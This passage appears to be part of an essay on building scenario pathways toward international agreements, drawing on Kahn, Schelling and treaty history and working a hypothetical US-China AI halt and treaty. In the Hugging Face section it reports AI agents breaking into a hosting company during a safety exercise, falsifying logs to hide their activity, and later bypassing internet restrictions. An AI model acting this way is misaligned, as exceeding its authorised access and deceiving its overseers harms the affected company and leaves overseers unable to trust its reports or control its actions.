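Designers can force events along by opening the game deep in the crisis, but this removes early decisions that the players might have made differently. deLeon says teams quite often refused to play such a scenario unless they could rewrite it. Designers who build forward can also be too cautious about what they allow to happen. In 1961 the Joint War Games Agency, which ran games for senior American officials, rejected two proposed games as too unrealistic. One was about a war between China and India and the other was about Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both events happened in 1962.

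Working backward keeps the end state in view but makes it easy to skip a decision, while working forward brings out the decisions but may lead to a different end state, so each method helps with what the other tends to miss. The two lines meet when the forward line ends in a situation that has everything the next step on the backward line requires. In the AI example, the forward line runs from a disaster to two frightened governments, and the backward line requires two governments willing to halt together. Fear alone isn't enough, since a frightened government may speed up its own programme, so the builder still has to find a reason for the two to cooperate.

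### What a step has to contain

A complete step states who acts, what they decide, why, by what means and when, and which earlier step it depends on. The dates let a reader check that there is enough time, and the dependencies show which later steps fail if an earlier one does. An accident needs the same details because, as Schelling argued, accidents lead to war only through the decisions people make about them.

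Cold War analysts often neglected the attacker's motive. Michaels examines a scenario that Americans used to justify building more nuclear weapons. In it, the Soviet Union destroys US missiles and bombers on the ground and then threatens the cities. Critics argued at length about whether this would work, pointing out that American submarines at sea could still retaliate, but few asked what the Soviet leaders would want. In 1983 a group of Harvard experts described a hypothetical attack on American missile silos that killed 15 million people. They attributed it to "a deep crisis over the status of Berlin" without explaining how the crisis led to the attack.

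Michaels would require a scenario of nuclear use to explain four things:

- why nuclear weapons would serve the leaders' political aims better than the alternatives;
- what extreme circumstances would make them abandon a long-standing policy of not using the weapons;
- who would decide, and at what moment;
- how those people recognise that their decision would change international politics.

Comparing a decision with its alternatives matters outside nuclear strategy too. A government with a good reason to accept inspections may have a better reason to refuse them, so the scenario writer has to explain why it prefers one decision to the others. Davis and Bennett (2021), in *Nuclear-Use Cases for Contemplating Crisis and Conflict on the Korean Peninsula*, built their ten cases partly by asking how a national leader might decide to use nuclear weapons first.

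Kahn defended unlikely scenarios by saying that when he had his colleagues write one for the outbreak of the First World War, the result seemed too implausible. Michaels replies that policy analysis has to start from how governments have behaved, so a scenario that departs from that record needs some new element to explain why. In the AI example, step 1 is meant to provide that element.

### Kahn's ladder: dividing a leap into small moves

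A scenario builder can answer the common claim that "nobody would ever go that far" by breaking the path into steps that somebody might take one at a time. Kahn did this for nuclear war in *On Escalation* (1965), with a ladder of 44 rungs leading from a diplomatic crisis to all-out destruction.

The British magazine Prospect describes the rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder. The first three are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. Rungs 4 to 9 run from a "Confrontation of Wills" to "Dramatic Military Confrontations". Large conventional war is rung 12, and the first use of nuclear weapons comes at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War". Kahn thought the other side would presumably accept this first use as an accident or a limited episode. By rung 38 the two sides have repeatedly attacked each other's missile silos, and Kahn still hoped they could spare the cities.

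At each rung of the ladder, a leader compares the next move with the consequences of staying put or backing down. After a large conventional war has begun, backing down may harm him far more than it would have at rung 3, while the next move may look small. Someone who says that no leader would go from a quarrel to the destruction of cities is comparing the bottom of the ladder with the top, a choice that no leader has to make.

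This answer works only if each move is one that somebody might make, and some of Kahn's moves are much bigger than others. He marked thresholds between groups of rungs, and suggested imagining a lift in a department store with seven floors, each offering several options. Daniel Post of the US Naval War College gives an example from the war in Ukraine, where flying more sorties is hardly escalation but a Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level. The move to rung 15 crosses the hardest threshold, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Adding more rungs below it doesn't make that move easier. But the objector can now identify the move he thinks nobody would make, and the two sides can argue about that.

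Kahn drew the ladder to counter the idea that escalation would lead unstoppably to disaster. Leaders could stop on a rung or climb back down, so the small steps that make the top reachable also give them chances to turn back.

Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, objects that this way of thinking relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. It also assumed that Soviet commanders would respect the rungs, and Krepon says people learned after the Cold War that this was badly mistaken. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that the British and French lacked the weapons to go through Kahn's phases. The historian Beatrice Heuser doubts that each side would read the other's signals correctly. Kahn acknowledged this problem, drew a different ladder for the Soviet Union, and called the ladder a metaphor and a "scenario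 generator". Krepinevich and Cohn (2016), in *Rethinking Armageddon*, think the ladder's structure badly needs updating, because Kahn worked when the US-Soviet rivalry dominated thinking about escalation.

These are strong objections to using the ladder as a guide to controlling a war. They are weaker against using it to answer the claim that "nobody would ever go that far", because leaders who panic or misread a signal could reach the top by skipping rungs. But they show that a path of calm, deliberate moves depends on conditions that its builder should state. In the AI example, the temporary halt depends on each government believing that the other has stopped.

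### How much detail is enough

A sentence such as "after long negotiations, the two governments agree to inspections" is too short because it doesn't explain the decision that the objector considers impossible. A page about the negotiations has the same problem if it describes the hotel and the weather but not why Beijing signed.

deLeon warns game designers against both extremes. Players can absorb only so much information, and fine detail distracts the writer from his purpose. The right amount also depends on the players. High-school students in one simulation needed a detailed scenario, while RAND's experts could fill in a vaguer one themselves, although their knowledge might also lead them to reject it.

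A pathway should explain why each actor would take a step and how they could. Other details add conditions the argument does not need. If the builder writes that a particular senator proposes the halt in March 2031, the objector can point out that she is retiring in 2030, even though her retirement has nothing to do with whether governments could agree to a halt. "A senior American official" and "2031" would be enough, unless the argument depends on who she is or the month.

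### The AI example in full

The table sets out the five steps in this form. The dates and details are inventions for illustration.

| Step | Actor | Decision | Motive | Means | Date | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system does serious damage in both countries | A company that publishes AI models for anyone to use | Releases a model before finishing its safety tests; copies later shut down payment systems in both countries | To publish before a rival does | Banks in both countries use the model to run their networks | 2029 | The present |
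| 2. Both governments conclude that they share the danger | The US president and China's leader | Accept that the failure was not an attack by the other side and could happen again | Retaliation would be costly, and each needs the other's records to trace the fault | Investigators compare records and find the same fault, which arose in training | 2030 | Step 1 |
| 3. They agree a temporary reciprocal halt | The same two leaders, after a proposal from Washington | Stop the largest training runs for six months | Each wants time to look for the fault in its newer systems, but will not stop alone | Each switches off listed training centres, and the other checks the fall in power use | 2031 | Step 2 |
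| 4. A treaty with inspections enters into force | Both governments and their legislatures | Approve the treaty | Training has resumed, and each fears what the other may be running unseen | Inspectors use methods that the two sides developed from checks during the halt | 2034 | Step 3 |
| 5. The treaty survives its first alleged violation | Both governments | Beijing admits inspectors after an American accusation, and Washington stays in | If the treaty ended, each would lose its view of the other's data centres | Inspectors visit the suspected site | 2037 | Step 4 |

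Step 2 is the weakest, because a disaster could just as easily make each government blame the other and speed up its own work. A bad version reads: "Horrified by the disaster, the two governments realise that AI threatens all humanity and put aside their rivalry." This doesn't show either leader making a decision or any evidence that would persuade them, and it removes the rivalry, which is the objector's main reason for doubting the treaty.

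A better version reads: "In 2030 each leader at first suspects the other of sabotage. Banks in both countries have lost money, and neither country's investigators can trace the fault from their own records. The two teams exchange records and trace it to the training of a model that banks in both countries had installed. Both leaders announce that there was no attack, because retaliating would hurt their own countries and end the exchange before they know whether their newer systems have the same fault." The governments are still rivals, and each cooperates for its own reasons. The correction also adds a condition that an objector can challenge, which is that both sides hand over genuine records.

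The weakest step deserves the most work, because if one step in a pathway cannot happen, the steps that depend on it cannot happen either. deLeon quotes Harvey DeWeerd, whom he considers a master of scenario writing, as saying that in a well-developed scenario the credibility of the rest makes up for one weak element. That may be true of a game, where the players mainly need a believable setting.

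The builder then marks the points where events could go another way. Before the investigators meet, either leader could order retaliation or refuse to share records that expose weaknesses in his country's banks. During the halt, either government could keep training at an unlisted site, which monitoring the listed sites' power use would not reveal. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, says that backcasting also identifies early decisions that keep a distant goal within reach. In this scenario, one such decision is the banks' choice to keep detailed records of what their AI systems do, since the investigators would otherwise have nothing to compare.

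Finally, the builder crosses out each step to see whether the actors in the next one would still have the motive and means to take it. Suppose an earlier draft had mass protests in both countries between steps 1 and 2. The leaders already have reasons to cooperate, so the builder can cut the protests and avoid an argument about whether Beijing would tolerate them. The builder keeps the temporary halt because, on this path, it gives inspectors methods that both governments have tried, though other treaties might come about without one.

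## Adding a shock: attacks, accidents and war scares

A shock is a step, such as an attack, an accident or a war scare, that suddenly changes the conditions under which a government has been refusing to agree to something. In the AI example, the shock is step 1, when payment systems fail in both countries.

A shock can change what leaders believe, because a minister who thought a failure couldn't happen has now seen one. It can weaken the opponents of a measure, as when an industry that has called its product safe for years loses the public's trust. It can remove options, such as putting the matter off until after an election. It can also shorten the time for deciding, so that leaders take whichever proposal is ready. All of these effects can also work against the pathway. For example, leaders in a hurry may retaliate because that is the plan they have ready. "After the disaster, everything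 changed" is therefore incomplete as a step, because it doesn't explain why people changed their minds in the direction the pathway requires.

### Schelling on accidents and decisions

In his article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Thomas Schelling, who ran the Berlin crisis games, examined how an accident could lead to war. He complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists. It was easy to imagine a radar operator mistaking a meteor for a missile, but few people had traced how the mistake would start a war.

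The novelists had mostly avoided the question as well. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* begins after the war, so it can cover the causes briefly: an Albanian bomb on Naples, another of unknown origin on Tel Aviv, and a few rushed decisions. *Red Alert*, a paperback thriller by Peter Bryant, was the exception. Its central character is a general in the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. He believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that his country will be at a severe disadvantage unless it strikes first, so he tries to commit his government to an attack.

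Schelling thought Bryant's book more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how war might start. He supposed that Bryant had invented the crucial details, so he didn't read it as evidence that the real Strategic Air Command was badly run. He admired Bryant for using his ingenuity "to make the problem hard". The same standard suits a scenario argument. If the builder makes the path to disaster easy by leaving out existing safeguards, an objector can dismiss the scenario by naming one of them.

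In the last part of the novel, the American and Soviet governments bargain to prevent the war. Schelling found the details less plausible but thought that nobody else had looked closely at such a moment. He asked what, apart from luck, determines whether a false alarm leads to war. He answered that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, so governments have to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

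A government might decide to attack after a false alarm because it expects to do much worse if the other side strikes first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 80 units in a war it started, 100 in a war the other side started, and nothing if neither attacked. Let p be the probability that the other side is about to attack. The expected loss is 100p from waiting and 80 from attacking, so attacking looks better only if p is above 0.8. Now suppose that a surprise attack would destroy most of the government's missiles on the ground, raising its loss from being attacked first to 400. Attacking then looks better once p passes 0.2, and a strange radar signal might be enough to raise p that far. The other government is making the same calculation, so each also has to consider that the other might attack out of fear.

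This is why Schelling preferred weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles in submarines, to warning systems that gave a president fifteen minutes to decide. He also distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Always keeping some bombers in the air might cause more accidents, but commanders who knew those bombers were safe would have less reason to act on an ambiguous warning. The same accident can lead to different decisions, so a scenario has to describe the leaders' position when it happens.

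### Crash disarmament

The article also makes its own scenario argument, about arms control. In 1960 Schelling saw little urgency about arms control in Washington or Moscow, and a great deal of propaganda. He then supposed that an accident or misunderstanding took both countries to the brink of war, after which they might not be able to go back to the way things were. He thought the peace rested partly on inertia and on a failure to imagine war as real. Once each side had shown it was ready to attack, each would expect the other to attack at the first good opportunity.

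Standing down would be the first difficulty, because with both forces on extraordinary alert, whichever side relaxed first would be exposed. Each might admit observers it would normally refuse, on condition that the other did the same. The two governments might then improvise permanent safeguards against surprise attack, more drastic than any under discussion at the time. Schelling called this "crash disarmament" and thought it might suddenly become an important alternative to a nearly inevitable war.

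He answers the claim that "they would never accept inspectors" by describing a situation in which refusing is more dangerous. In a quiet year, a government that turns inspectors away loses very little, but on the brink of war, turning them away may lead to war. Neither side has to trust the other or abandon its aims. Step 3 of the AI example, the temporary halt, follows the same reasoning.

But the fear that makes inspection attractive also makes attacking first attractive. Schelling showed only that leaders on the brink might choose to disarm, and only if somebody had already worked out the safeguards. He warned that arms control may not be able to wait once governments suddenly want it, so he urged people to prepare for that moment "in ideas and material".

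### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists later reached a similar conclusion about ordinary domestic policy. In the late 1970s, John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport, and he published the results in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before any politician wants it, while elections and the public mood change for other reasons. A policy window is a short period in which an advocate can attach a ready proposal to a problem that politicians have just begun to care about. Kingdon thought a disaster seldom opens a window alone, and more often strengthens a worry that people already had.

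In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He called a sudden, rare and harmful event a potential focusing event if the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. It is only "potential" because some disasters lead to no change in policy. The outcome depended largely on who was already organised. Seismologists and engineers had proposals ready when an earthquake struck, but there was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 ended a deadlock over oil-spill liability that had lasted more than a decade, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

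Kingdon and Birkland wrote about one country, whose legislature can act by majority vote. A shock has to do more to get two rival governments to act together, since either can refuse.

### Shocks that brought agreement, and one that did not

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. A month earlier, most diplomats would have thought it fanciful for the Council to order such changes to every country's laws. Many of the provisions came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified by the time of the attacks. The attacks did not settle the old dispute over what terrorism is, and the resolution does not define the word.

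The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was close to the situation Schelling had imagined. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the crisis, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline, which Schelling and others had suggested before the crisis. The hotline was cheap, addressed a problem both sides had just experienced, and didn't require either to give up weapons. A partial ban on nuclear tests followed that summer, but crash disarmament did not. The Soviet Union went on building missiles until it roughly matched the United States, and neither country admitted inspectors to its missile bases. The crisis supports Schelling's claim that a near-war can bring rivals to an agreement, but not his suggestion that the agreement might be drastic.

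In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and diplomats had already spent six years negotiating a protocol to add one. The United States had rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The administration did not change its mind after the attacks. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the protocol was abandoned. The government spent heavily on vaccines and biodefence instead.

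So a prepared proposal isn't enough if a government that must consent to it recently rejected it for reasons the shock doesn't change. The anthrax letters may even have strengthened those reasons, because a country that expects biological attacks has more biodefence work to protect. Also, nobody knew at the time who had sent the letters. The FBI concluded years later that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, whom inspections of foreign laboratories would not have stopped.

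Lists of shocks that led to agreements usually make shocks look more productive than they are. People compiling them tend to start with a famous agreement and look for an alarming event before it, which they can nearly always find. This method misses shocks that led to no agreement. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The incident led to no agreement, and the public did not hear of it until the 1990s.

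Suppose that three of thirty crises led to agreements. Someone who starts with the agreements will find a crisis before each one and may conclude that crises bring agreements, although 27 of the crises did not. It is fairer to list every event of one kind and then check what followed each. One genuine case still refutes the claim that no shock could ever make rivals cooperate.

### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

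The events of 2026 are a useful recent test because nobody picked them for their outcome. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models, which are AI programs that carry out long series of actions by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to download. Nearly 700 agents took part during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) reports that the company found on 20 July, only a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

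The companies responded first. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced this to a new incident on 20 September.

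On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel through which the United States and China would tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

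The dates don't strongly support the idea that the breach frightened the two governments into cooperating. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, two months before the breach, and Fudan University (2026) credited that meeting with helping to bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue. American officials were also already working on reviews of new models, and Fortune (2026) traced the government's voluntary scheme for checking models before release to an executive order of 2 June. The first round of US-China talks on AI took place within the regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The channel and the dialogue might well have come about without the breach.

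Better evidence of cause would be a leader who had opposed a measure, changed his mind and gave the event as his reason. Trump gave no sign of this. Before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026) recalled that at the time of the summit he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The case is stronger for OpenAI's August pause, since OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. But the breach may not have been the only reason for the pause, as Reuters had reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI was also worried about what its next model could do.

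The breach may have affected what the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to notify the other country would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources, as had happened in July. He added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. In September they had done neither. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the White House had given no starting date and had not defined which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

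The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these arrangements limits AI training or lets inspectors into data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

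Congress did not pass a law either. By mid-September the window for acting before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later the senators leading the bipartisan negotiations said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked another safety bill, from the Democratic senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and proposals were ready, but the politics had not changed.

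The politics may since have begun to change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. In early December there was still no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The oil-spill law took seventeen months, and if Congress took as long to respond to the breach, it would act by December 2027.

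Another shock had come in late October, when the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected that a businesswoman close to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was working for China. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal strengthened a push in both parties for tighter controls on selling chips to China. Within half a year, separate events had given Washington reasons both to talk to Beijing about AI and to shut it out. Anyone who adds a helpful shock to a pathway should also expect less helpful ones.

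The breach killed nobody and mainly damaged one American company, so it is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a failure that hurt millions of people in both countries. But it shows that a smaller shock can attract a lot of attention without producing a binding limit.

### Choosing a shock for the AI example

A shock is easier to defend if it is the smallest one that could lead to the next step. The scenario's writer can start from real events that didn't have that effect and add only what they lacked. The Hugging Face breach wasn't enough, so in step 1 the damage reaches the public in both countries. The shock doesn't need to kill thousands of people. A larger disaster is harder to believe and would have other effects, including demands for revenge.

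The kind of damage matters as well as the amount. If the failure hit missile warning systems, each government might fear that it was about to lose its weapons, and Schelling's reasons for striking quickly would apply. A failure of payment systems is frightening and expensive, but both countries can still defend themselves while they investigate. Their leaders can therefore wait a few weeks for evidence, which step 2 requires.

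The cause has to be something people can discover, and it has to be a reason to adopt the measure at the end of the path. In step 1, the culprit is "a company that publishes AI models for anyone to use", but its nationality isn't given. If the company is American, Beijing will blame it and demand limits on American companies only. The builder could place the company in a third country and have it build its model from parts published by both American and Chinese laboratories. An objector may point out that this is convenient for the argument, and the extra condition also makes the whole path less likely. But without something like it, the two governments have little reason to see the danger as shared.

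Governments also tend to choose the least demanding remedy that seems to deal with the problem, as they did with the hotline. After a payments failure, they could ban the open publication of powerful models or order banks to keep a backup system, without restricting training. The builder can answer this objection only if the investigators find that the fault arose in training and that the laboratories' own unpublished systems could have it too. That finding, already included in step 2, matters more to the path than the size of the disaster.

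Someone must also have prepared the response before the shock. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that mistakes by military AI would keep killing people until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. He complained that there were too few concrete scenarios of how such errors could start or worsen a war, and said people should do "this homework before paying a terrible price". In the AI example, this preparation means having a working incident channel and a draft of the temporary halt. At the end of 2026 the channel was little more than a promise, so the pathway needs an earlier step. In 2028, say, both governments require their companies to report serious failures, agree on which reports to pass on, and practise exchanging records. Without this step, the investigators in step 2 would have to invent their procedures while each government suspected the other of an attack.

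Finally, the builder has to explain why the shock does not produce the opposite reaction. Cuba was followed by more missiles and the anthrax letters by more biodefence, so the objector has history on his side if he predicts that both governments will respond to the failure by racing harder. With these changes, steps 1 and 2 might read:

"In 2029 payments stop for four days in both countries. Banks in each had installed the same freely available model, which a company in a third country had built from American and Chinese work. Each government suspects the other, but neither is losing the means to defend itself, and both use the incident channel their officials have practised on since 2028. In 2030 their investigators trace the failure to a fault that arose in training. Tests for such faults had missed it, and neither government's experts can tell whether their own newest systems have it."

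The last sentence is meant to answer the prediction of a race. A leader who speeds up would train more systems with a fault his own experts cannot detect, and would then have to rely on them. He might do it anyway if he believed his engineers would find the fault first or the other side would not slow down. The discovery gives him a reason to want a pause, but he still has no reason to expect his rival to keep to one.

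## Adding a treaty

A leader who wants a pause but expects his rival to cheat needs a way to check on the rival. Scenario writers often supply one in four words: "they sign a treaty." Those words stand for at least six steps:

1. Negotiators agree on the terms, including what the treaty limits and how each side will check on the other.
2. The governments sign.
3. Each country ratifies, which means that it formally agrees to be bound.
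4. The treaty enters into force, once enough countries (or the right ones) have ratified.
5. Inspectors start work.
6. Somebody suspects a violation, and the parties respond.

Different people decide at different steps, so a treaty can fail at any of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, has stalled at ratification. The United States and China both signed it on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999 and China has never ratified it. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, so either refusal is enough to keep it out of force, and it is still not in force thirty years later. It may have had some effect anyway, since neither government announced a nuclear explosion in the quarter-century after signing. But the agreed version of the AI claim requires a treaty in force, so if that treaty had a similar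 outcome, the objector would still be right.

A scenario builder can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by having the president make an executive agreement, which is still binding under international law. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers this way in 1972, and Congress approved the agreement by simple majorities. A later president can easily leave such an agreement, but ratified treaties are not much safer, since presidents have left some of them without asking the Senate.

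### How long it takes

The dates of earlier agreements show whether a pathway allows enough time.

| Agreement | Start of talks | Signed or adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
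| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | Needs an annex, then 60 ratifications |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty took only two months from signature to entry into force, but by then the governments had been arguing about inspection for almost five years. Kahn described the start of that argument in *Arms Control*, a 1960 issue of *Daedalus*. In the summer of 1958, Western and Eastern experts agreed that about 180 monitoring stations worldwide, including about 21 in the Soviet Union, could detect any test above five kilotons. Within months the Western experts decided they had been wrong by a factor of at least four. Others then worked out how to hide small tests from the system almost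 completely, by exploding the bombs in large holes or in outer space. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal and banned only tests that each side could expect to detect from outside the other's territory, so it needed no inspectors.

The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement also put off their hardest problem, which was how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The World Health Assembly adopted the main text in May 2025 but left this problem to an annex, which it asked for by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. A scenario with the step "the world adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025" therefore skips the hardest part.

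In the AI example, the temporary halt is in 2031 and the treaty enters into force in 2034. Three years is quick for a treaty with inspections. From the start of talks, the INF Treaty took six and a half years to enter into force, and START I took twelve and a half. If the AI treaty took as long as START I, and talks began at the start of 2032, it would enter into force in the middle of 2044. That would leave eighteen months before the end of 2045 for somebody to allege a violation and for the treaty to survive the allegation. The builder can keep 2034 if the two sides try out their inspection methods during the halt, but should admit that the date is optimistic.

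Inspection adds further delay. Kahn estimated that it would take two to five years after signature to install and test an inspection network for nuclear explosions. If AI inspection takes as long and the governments sign in 2033, it may not be working properly until 2038, a year after the accusation in step 5.

### What a treaty does in a pathway

A treaty can be the end state, as it is in the AI example. In other pathways, a modest treaty is a step toward a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than researching the ozone layer and sharing information about it. But it also gave them a place to negotiate, and two years later they agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The temporary halt in the AI example is a similar step.

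A treaty can also be a step in a pathway to disaster, by giving governments false confidence. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme. In a similar AI pathway, a government that believed its rival had stopped training might cut the intelligence work that would have shown the training was continuing.

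Inspections can be dangerous because they can reveal a country's weaknesses. Kahn pointed out that in 1951 American bombers were on a few bases, had almost no warning system, and would have needed hours to take off. A handful of Soviet planes might have destroyed most of them. He thought some inspection schemes would have made this obvious to Stalin's advisers, so the United States would have needed to fix the problem before it could safely discuss how to control surprise attacks. Similarly, inspectors who learn where a country's data centres are and how it protects them also learn what to attack or steal.

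Finally, a treaty may restrain governments for years and then end. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

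Before that date, a pathway to a larger American or Russian arsenal had to include a step in which one of the two countries broke the treaty or withdrew from it. That step is no longer necessary. Both countries could expand their arsenals, since they have spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. But the pathway still has to include a motive, because the end of a limit does not give either country a reason to exceed it.

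### Whether treaties work

A treaty can enter into force and change very little. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure how much treaties change. Steven Hoffman described the work on the website of Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies.

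They concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties were the exception and consistently succeeded. Treaties that had an effect seemed to work more through governments adopting new norms and influencing one another than through slower legal processes. Of the features negotiators could choose, only enforcement looked capable of making treaties outside trade and finance work better. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman say only that enforcement "could" do so.

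The review examined evaluations of a small fraction of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist, although *Lessons for COP30*, published by the environmental news site Earth.Org, calls it an analysis of 250,000 agreements. Researchers can only evaluate treaties whose effects somebody has measured, and it is hard to measure a war that a treaty may have prevented. Countries also choose which treaties to join. If they mostly join those they would have obeyed anyway, even the successful treaties may have achieved less than it appears.

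An average across many treaties also cannot show that a particular one would fail. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, and *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Its members agreed to restrict trade in those substances with non-members, so it had some features of a trade treaty. The review therefore doesn't support the claim that a working AI treaty is impossible, but it does give scenario builders a reason not to treat entry into force as success. A builder should specify what a government would lose by breaking the treaty and who would impose that loss.

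### Kahn on cheating

Kahn thought that cheats had large advantages over inspectors, as shown in the passages from *On Thermonuclear War* that John Wohlstetter (2010) collects in *Herman Kahn: Public Nuclear Strategy 50 Years Later*. Any nuclear power could easily hide hundreds of bombs before total disarmament began, and these would give it an enormous advantage if the agreement later broke down. The people who write the rules have to foresee every method of cheating for years ahead, using only the kinds of inspection that all sides will accept. The cheat knows everything they knew when they wrote the rules, and has as long as the agreement lasts to find a way round them.

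Detecting a treaty violation might not settle the matter. Kahn expected the evidence to be ambiguous and the violator to exploit that. If the evidence came from spies or an unfriendly government, the violator would say the source had made it up. He could also claim that the other side had cheated first, or that historical necessity had left him no choice.

Kahn kept to this view in *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984), where he wrote that nobody could reliably verify a freeze on nuclear weapons. But he thought governments should pursue arms control even at great risk, because an uncontrolled arms race was probably riskier.

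Robert Bowie, the director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, replied in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Kahn's article. He argued that inspection only has to make cheating not worth the risk, and that requiring it to be infallible would rule out almost all arms control. Inspectors can miss small violations as long as they are likely to catch significant ones early enough for the other side to respond.

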